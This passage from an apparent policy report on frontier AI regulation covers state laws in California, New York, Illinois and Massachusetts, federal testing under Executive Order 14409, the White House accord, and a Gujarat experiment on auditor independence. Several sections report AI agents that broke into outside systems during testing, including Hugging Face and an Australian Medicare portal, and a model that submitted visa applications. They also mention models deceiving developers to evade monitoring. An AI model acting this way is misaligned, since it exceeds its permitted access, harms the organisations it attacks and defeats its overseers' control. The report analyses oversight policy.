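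How much evidence California's law produces depends on choices the state makes at the start. The study highlights three: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that California strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

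The concern about incidents has a basis in the wording of SB 53, which counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring also counts if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, so unless the deception clause applied, OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the breach.

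Several contributors to the study now have an interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, now works at the office that receives the incident reports. Still, the study recommends more outside checking than developers currently face in California, which a study biased toward developers would be unlikely to do.

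### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's SB 53. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and a similar duty to publish a framework.

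New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labour law. Like California's law, it requires developers to disclose what testing third parties did but does not require them to hire any.

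Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Much as in California, developers must publish a framework, update it every year and issue reports on new models, but they must also commission an independent audit every year. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* adds that the law sets rules on what auditors can see, how long companies keep the results and what they publish.

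The audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework and makes the disclosures the law requires. Suppose a company commits in its framework to asking every new model 200 questions about dangerous viruses. The auditor can confirm that the company asked all 200 and recorded the answers honestly, but the company passes even if 200 questions are too few to reveal what the model can do. The audit closes the gap that ARI found in SB 53, but the developer still decides what counts as adequate testing.

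| State | Outside checks required | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | None | – | The company's account of any outside testing |
| New York (RAISE Act) | None | – | The company's account of any outside testing |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Audit of compliance | Yearly | Audit results, under the law's publication rules |
| Massachusetts (Senate bill) | Audit of compliance; evaluation of the models | Yearly; at least every 120 days | Redacted reports on both |

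*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that the three enacted laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker argument against outside evaluation, because a legislature can require an evaluation and let the evaluators choose the method, as the Massachusetts bill does.

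### Section 164 in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts provision is Section 164 of S.3228, an economic development bill that also covers housing, electric scooters and happy hours. Its base text, in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), copies much of SB 53, including the thresholds. It would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore be more likely to qualify.

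During the debate, senators added independent testing through amendment 471, the text of which appears in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). Large developers would commission a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois. They would also publish a risk report at least every 180 days and have independent evaluators examine their models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would have four main tasks:

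1. They would make their own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk, taking the company's safeguards into account.
2. They would assess how well the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes the risks greater or harder to monitor.
3. They would review the company's latest risk report, including its reasoning and whether its redactions were appropriate.
4. They would state whether they disagreed with any of the company's claims.

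Evaluators could use the developer's most capable models, read unredacted documents and ask questions that the company would have to answer within reason. The company could require them to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The text does not expressly include access to the weights or the right to fine-tune a model, so evaluators would have to show that such access was "reasonably necessary". Their access would be less certain than the access the European Commission can demand.

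#### Who would choose and pay the evaluators

The developer would choose its evaluators and could divide the work among several. It would pay them at market rates unless the state had arranged other funding, and payment could not depend on the findings. Evaluators would have to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. They would have to certify this in writing to the attorney general, listing their funding and other recent work for the developer.

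These rules are hard to reconcile. An evaluator with two large clients depends financially on both, even if neither ties its fee to the result, and it knows that it may lose the next contract four months later if its report is unwelcome. The amendment would partly address this by requiring the attorney general to set standards for evaluators and, if legislators provided the money, to supply government funding or arrange a shared pool. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on their record of finding real problems.

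The attorney general would have a year to produce this plan, but the duty to commission evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first met the definition of a large developer, whichever came later. The first evaluations could therefore take place before anyone had set standards for the evaluators.

#### What would follow a bad result

The evaluator would have to publish its report, with only limited redactions, within 30 days of giving it to the company, and the company would have to link to the published version. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) points out that the state could not use the findings to halt development. A company could also keep selling the model after a damning report.

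The findings could still matter legally. If the report showed that the company had broken its own framework or made false statements about risk, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a company refused to hire an evaluator, the attorney general would probably have to sue over the missing documents, because neither the base text nor the amendment lists that refusal as a violation. Regulators elsewhere could also read the report, including the European Commission, which does have the power to restrict a model.

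Publication is a mild measure and easy to justify under a proportionality test. It is less clear whether publication would achieve its aim, because it relies on customers, investors or other governments to act on what they read.

#### The companies' dispute

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could strengthen cybersecurity.

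The comparison is fair, but it partly supports the bill, since checking the brake lights does not reveal a faulty engine. The warning about delay is weaker. Amendment 471 ties evaluations to the calendar and to risk reports and does not require one before a release, though a company might choose to hold back a model while a critical report was due. Staffing is the more serious practical problem, because a small group of specialists would have to evaluate every large developer thoroughly about three times a year.

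#### Where the bill stands

The Massachusetts House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July 2026, with no provisions on frontier AI. The Senate replaced the text with its own later that month. Since 30 July, a conference committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to reconcile the two versions. The committee includes Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the bill was still stuck on 3 December. The House's chief negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while the Senate's budget chair, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

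The session ends on 5 January 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over. Both chambers must pass the same text by then, and Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal had no such safeguards, must also agree. Negotiators have a strong reason to reach a deal because the wider bill funds research and housing, but they could easily reach one by dropping the AI section.

### Licensed private verifiers

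As introduced in 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. If a certified model contributed to an injury and the victim sued, the developer could have used its certificate to contest liability.

One argument for this design is that private verifiers can pay market salaries, while a state government would struggle even more than the EU's AI Office to recruit specialists. Verifiers can also revise their methods without waiting for a legislature. The state then has to supervise only a handful of verifiers instead of judging every model itself. Protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to join voluntarily, and some would value knowing in advance what a court would regard as reasonable care.

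Critics answer that verifiers would compete by being lenient. Developers want the certificate because it helps them defend against lawsuits, so they will tend to choose the verifier most likely to grant one. Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay, had a similar incentive and gave top grades to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. This legal protection makes a lenient certificate more harmful, because it also weakens the victim's claim.

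Defenders rely on the threat of losing a state licence, and on concern for reputation, to keep verifiers strict. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But Andersen collapsed after Enron's investors had lost their money, and a verifier of catastrophic risks might approve weak safeguards for years before the mistake came to light. Customers would also find it hard to tell strict verifiers from lax ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes that there is little agreement among experts even on what the key risks are. A regulator could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from a common fund. Researchers tested this arrangement on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

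Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access to models as well as for fees. METR, a non-profit evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models while investigating the Hugging Face breach. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says that OpenAI provided the access free and that the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. Few evaluators could afford that much access themselves, which is an argument for legally requiring companies to provide it.

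#### What became law

Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The laws mainly create a licensing system. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of auditors. California's Government Operations Agency must begin certifying the organisations by 1 January 2028 and open the register by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not carry out "covered" audits.

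Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An academic who tests a chatbot for dangerous answers would therefore probably not have to register. That matters because uninvited testers have sometimes found problems that official testers missed.

California has begun to license auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex to expect further rules and called 2027 "the year of the AI audit". Lawmakers have already proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the leading AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a state licensing system for verifiers, and its legislature could consider a bill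 in early 2027.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws on subjects it regulates, a power known as pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the clause. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, because an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

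The federal government still opposes state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while relying on voluntary testing and a White House accord for its own oversight. Center Forward (2026) described talks on a national framework in April 2026, but Congress has not passed one.

Opponents of the state laws also make a constitutional argument. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, contend that Congress should govern the national market for AI models and states should police harmful uses within their borders. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that excessively burden trade between states, even if Congress has not acted. In their view, proposals like those in California and New York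 impose costs across the country that far outweigh the local benefits.

A judge applying this doctrine asks whether the burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit, much like the fourth question of the European proportionality test. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states, rejecting the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its main effects fall elsewhere. The legal scholar Frazier told Congress in 2025 that people wrongly read such decisions as relaxing the limits on states. Even so, SB 53 would be difficult to challenge, because a company with $500 million in revenue can publish a safety framework at little cost compared with the harm the law addresses. The frequent evaluations in Massachusetts would give challengers a stronger argument.

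### Whether states should act

The practical objection to state laws is that 50 sets of rules would burden companies without making anyone safer. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and about 11% became law, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the California laws but wants Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, and prefers that states follow Illinois in the meantime.

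The rules for frontier models are more uniform than those figures suggest. California, New York and the Massachusetts Senate use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and a developer could probably satisfy all of them with one framework. The main differences are the deadlines for reporting incidents and the role of outsiders. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would make the state laws a national standard in practice.

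Supporters of state action mostly agree that a federal law would be better. Moberg (2026) reports in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* that Finegold told an Axios event that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in. Sen. Jerry McNerney said in a statement from his office that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act. The argument for state action is persuasive while there is no federal law, particularly for reporting duties, which cost little and give Congress evidence for later legislation.

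The democratic objection is harder to dismiss, because if developers adopt the strictest state's rules everywhere, legislators in Boston will influence products used by Texans, who cannot vote them out. But Texans help elect Congress, which can replace the state rules whenever a majority agrees on something better.

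## Voluntary testing by the US government and the White House accord

With no federal law on frontier AI, the Trump administration has relied on two voluntary arrangements with developers, neither of which lets the government stop a release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let federal agencies test a model's hacking abilities before release. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to control their models more closely and to hire outside auditors.

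### Executive Order 14409

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. The law firm King & Spalding cites a Politico report that a May draft proposed a 90-day voluntary review. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. In the final version, the government asks for only a month of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

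The order applies to "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities reach a threshold on a classified set of tests. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The EU and California define their most closely regulated models partly by the amount of computing used in training. The order's threshold is better targeted, because it can include a small model that hacks well and leave out a large one that doesn't. But a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered and has to ask.

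A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen their defences. Under the order, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before the public release. If a company plans to release a model to a group of banks and power companies on 15 May and to the public on 1 June, the government could have it from 15 April.

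The order assigns the design of the tests and the framework for using them to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The tests cover only hacking. The order does not provide for checking whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

This narrow scope makes sense for an order that is mainly about defence. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and distribute repairs. If the NSA learns before release that a new model can exploit a common flaw in hospital software, hospitals may have time to fix the flaw before criminals get the model, even if the release isn't delayed.

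The order gives the government no power to move the date. Section 3 rules out using its provisions to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company could decline to take part, or it could hand over its model, be told that the model was dangerous and release it anyway. The government would then have to rely on another law, such as the export-control rules it used in June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

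Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". After returning to office in January 2025, Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results.

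### The role of CAISI

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, to test AI models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, according to a news report reproduced by techyes.

Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI, the civilian centre set up to test AI. It tells the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, so CAISI can advise on the framework but has no guaranteed part in the tests. Under the order, an intelligence agency decides which models matter. CAISI's access to models depends on the agreements it negotiates separately with companies.

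The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with Trump's instruction that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources. This raised concerns about the centre's independence. A tester who answers to the president's aides may hesitate to publish bad news about a company the president has praised, or feel pressure to find fault with one he dislikes. No public evidence shows that the arrangement has changed any result, but it makes the centre's findings less persuasive to anyone who distrusts the White House.

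### The unpublished framework

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the classified tests and the voluntary framework. They met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that on 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

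On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups from the left and right wrote to Trump. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts on AI but said the framework "must be public". A day later CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government had handed over 132 pages by mid-September, which revealed very little. The two sides reached an agreement over the lawsuit that month. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. No official version appears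 to have come out since.

There are good security reasons for keeping the tests themselves secret. Foreign intelligence services could learn from the questions which attacks the US government fears most. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to stay just below the threshold.

These reasons are much weaker for the framework. The order calls for a classified testing process but does not require the procedure for taking part to be classified. A hacker would gain little from knowing how a company applies, how the government protects a model it has borrowed, or how officials choose trusted partners. The government could publish these rules and withhold the test questions. The European Commission did something similar in July, when it adopted public rules on how it may evaluate a model without announcing what it will ask.

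The secrecy also has drawbacks. Members of Congress may be able to see classified material in private, but they cannot use it in a public debate about whether voluntary testing works. Voters cannot tell which companies have taken part. And smaller developers may be at a disadvantage, as *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues, because the large companies have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

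Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, says that the administration is regulating AI by secretly evaluating which models "can be released". His claim goes further than the order, which rules out a system of permits. But officials can pressure a company without formal power, and outsiders cannot judge how much pressure they apply while the procedure is secret. On balance, the administration has a good case for classifying the tests but not for withholding the rest of the procedure.

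### The agent incidents of summer 2026

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with some independence, for example by browsing the web or running programs. The incidents included OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and attacks by Claude on three organisations during testing, which Anthropic disclosed. In June an OpenAI agent also breached a government data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

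The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher controls on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The three-month delay may matter more than the damage, because a government cannot protect the people affected or check for similar breaches elsewhere until it knows what happened.

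In October a US State Department spokesman said that a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The White House's new AI task force responded by telling companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Congress has passed no law requiring such reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

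The incidents exposed a gap in Executive Order 14409. Its review comes shortly before a release, but the agents escaped during testing, when a company may not yet have decided whether to release the model. To prevent such breaches, a government has to look at how companies run their own tests. The September accord at least addresses this, because its promises cover a company's internal controls as well as the finished product.

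In late September the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI broke California's law against computer fraud, and they cite SB 53 to argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying the model acted on its own. If a court accepts this argument, developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents, regardless of what they have promised the president.

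Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the breach, and that the company ignored them. If the report is right, it shows that relying on internal safety teams is risky, because managers may not act on their warnings.

### The White House accord

The accord's formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

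The accord's four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*). It originally set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to the deadlines in the table (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
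|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To have its own staff monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
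| Board committee | To have an independent committee of directors review the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Companies in other industries use a similar structure for their finances, with internal auditors and an outside firm both reporting to a board committee. One advantage is that directors can hear bad news from more than one source. If OpenAI's staff had been able to take their worries to an outside auditor, managers would have found those worries harder to ignore.

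#### What the accord leaves undefined

It is unclear how much the auditors will examine. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the auditor will assess whether a company's controls are working. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, says auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditor is to "monitor model safety". The first task is an audit of controls, while the other two would require model evaluations and much more access.

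Several other matters remain open:

- The standards for controls are "internal", so each company can apparently write its own, as developers do under the state laws.
- The companies hire the auditors, and neither the reported terms nor the deadlines settle what makes an auditor independent or qualified.
- The auditors have no date by which to finish.
- There is no stated duty to publish what they find, or to act on it.

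Illinois law, by contrast, requires a yearly audit and sets rules on what the auditor can see. The accord covers companies across the country, but a company could meet the accord's December deadline by signing a contract that gives an auditor very little work.

Breaking the accord might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and falsely claiming in public to have passed an independent audit could count as deception. But Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

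#### What has happened since

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman, to lead the government's work on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI.

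It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other dual-use research, and the control of models. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force planned to consult frontier developers throughout. The advisers' report will cover more than Executive Order 14409 does, and could lead the government to test for more than hacking.

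No audit under the accord appears to have begun by early December. The only firm commitment so far is to hire the auditors, so it will probably be well into 2027 before anyone can judge their work.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

The best argument for the voluntary approach is speed, because a model that could help criminals break into hospitals can be released before a legislature acts. The agencies finished their framework in two months, and the companies set a date for hiring auditors about two months after signing the accord. The EU has put off its main high-risk rules until December 2027, and the Massachusetts bill may die in committee.

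Voluntary testing can also give the government better access. Under the order, agencies must protect a developer's secrets and limit how they use the model, so a company can share an unreleased system with less fear that it will leak. The government also knows about threats and weaknesses that it cannot describe to a private tester. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models under voluntary agreements.

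A voluntary scheme is also easier to change. The NSA can replace a test as soon as it no longer suits newer models, whereas legislators might need years to amend a threshold. When the White House presented the accord, Vice President JD Vance argued more broadly for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aims to leave room for innovation, including in safety.

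Some supporters do not consider the accord sufficient. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it in many ways a positive step but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

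Companies sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. But it made that decision alone and could reverse it without anyone's agreement, and the public had no independent test to judge either choice by.

### The critics' case

Critics doubt that competing companies will police themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, says only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete will reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, points to the hacking incidents and warns that the consequences will grow as models improve. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures.

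The companies' closeness to the White House adds to these doubts. The Straits Times reported that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes it harder to trust an arrangement that depends so much on the president's willingness to criticise the companies, though it doesn't show that Brockman influenced the accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

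The most specific proposals for improving the order come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director has a hand in setting the threshold and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable. Liu makes two recommendations:

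1. The Defense Department should appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.
2. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, should publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do.

The research centres are a good choice in some ways, because they already have secure buildings and specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers they would assess. Liu concedes that another layer of review would take time and money, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. That connection is also the proposal's weakness, because the NSA belongs to the same department. The assessors would be independent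 of the AI companies but much less independent of the agency whose judgement they were checking.

The second recommendation is easier to support. Published criteria would let a rural hospital or a small bank see whether it could apply, and would make favouritism easier to spot. They would reveal nothing about the tests, and the government could adopt them without waiting for Congress.

Neither recommendation would require a company to submit a model. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside the developer's own tests and independent outside assessment. It argues that these models may have new and poorly understood abilities, and that the government's expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing them. Microsoft develops AI models itself, so the rule could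 delay its own products, although a large company can also bear the cost of testing more easily than a small rival.

Mandatory testing would probably need an act of Congress, and there is little sign of one. Trump opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined the company leaders at the White House in September, said technological change had made the House's earlier proposals on AI obsolete and called consensus "elusive".

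## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the independence of AI testers

Under the EU's code of practice, the Illinois audit law and the White House accord, developers choose, and usually pay, the outsiders who check their work. The best evidence on how that affects findings comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where factories had long hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, left the others under the old rules, and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

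### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat High Court created India's first third-party environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could fine or close a plant whose report showed a violation.

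The rules for auditors looked strict. Each team of four needed degrees in particular sciences and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. California's new licensing system for AI auditors relies on similar safeguards.

But the plant still chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Auditors with a reputation for leniency got work, and those who agreed the result in advance could save the cost of taking samples. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated the real cost at roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

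### The reform

The experiment ran in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. It made four changes for the plants in the reformed group:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, using the same methods in the same places. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
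4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants still audited under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

### What changed

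Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for the fine particles in chimney smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors were apparently writing down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Nearly three-quarters of their figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

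The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group, so it is unlikely that the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. For particles, 39% of the auditors' figures in the reformed group still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

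About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had a record of violations.

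The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better information changed behaviour where punishment was likely, so AI laws that require an audit but attach no consequence to a bad one may do little.

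### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The researchers introduced the reform as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment, random assignment or repeat checks would achieve alone.

Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. But every auditor in the group became eligible at the same time, so something other than the bonus could have caused the increase. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise check there, which suggests that the prospect of a check improves accuracy by itself.

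The parts of the reform probably depend on one another. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants can keep looking for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, auditors cannot afford to take the samples. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the auditors' work, a dishonest auditor earns more for the same invented numbers.

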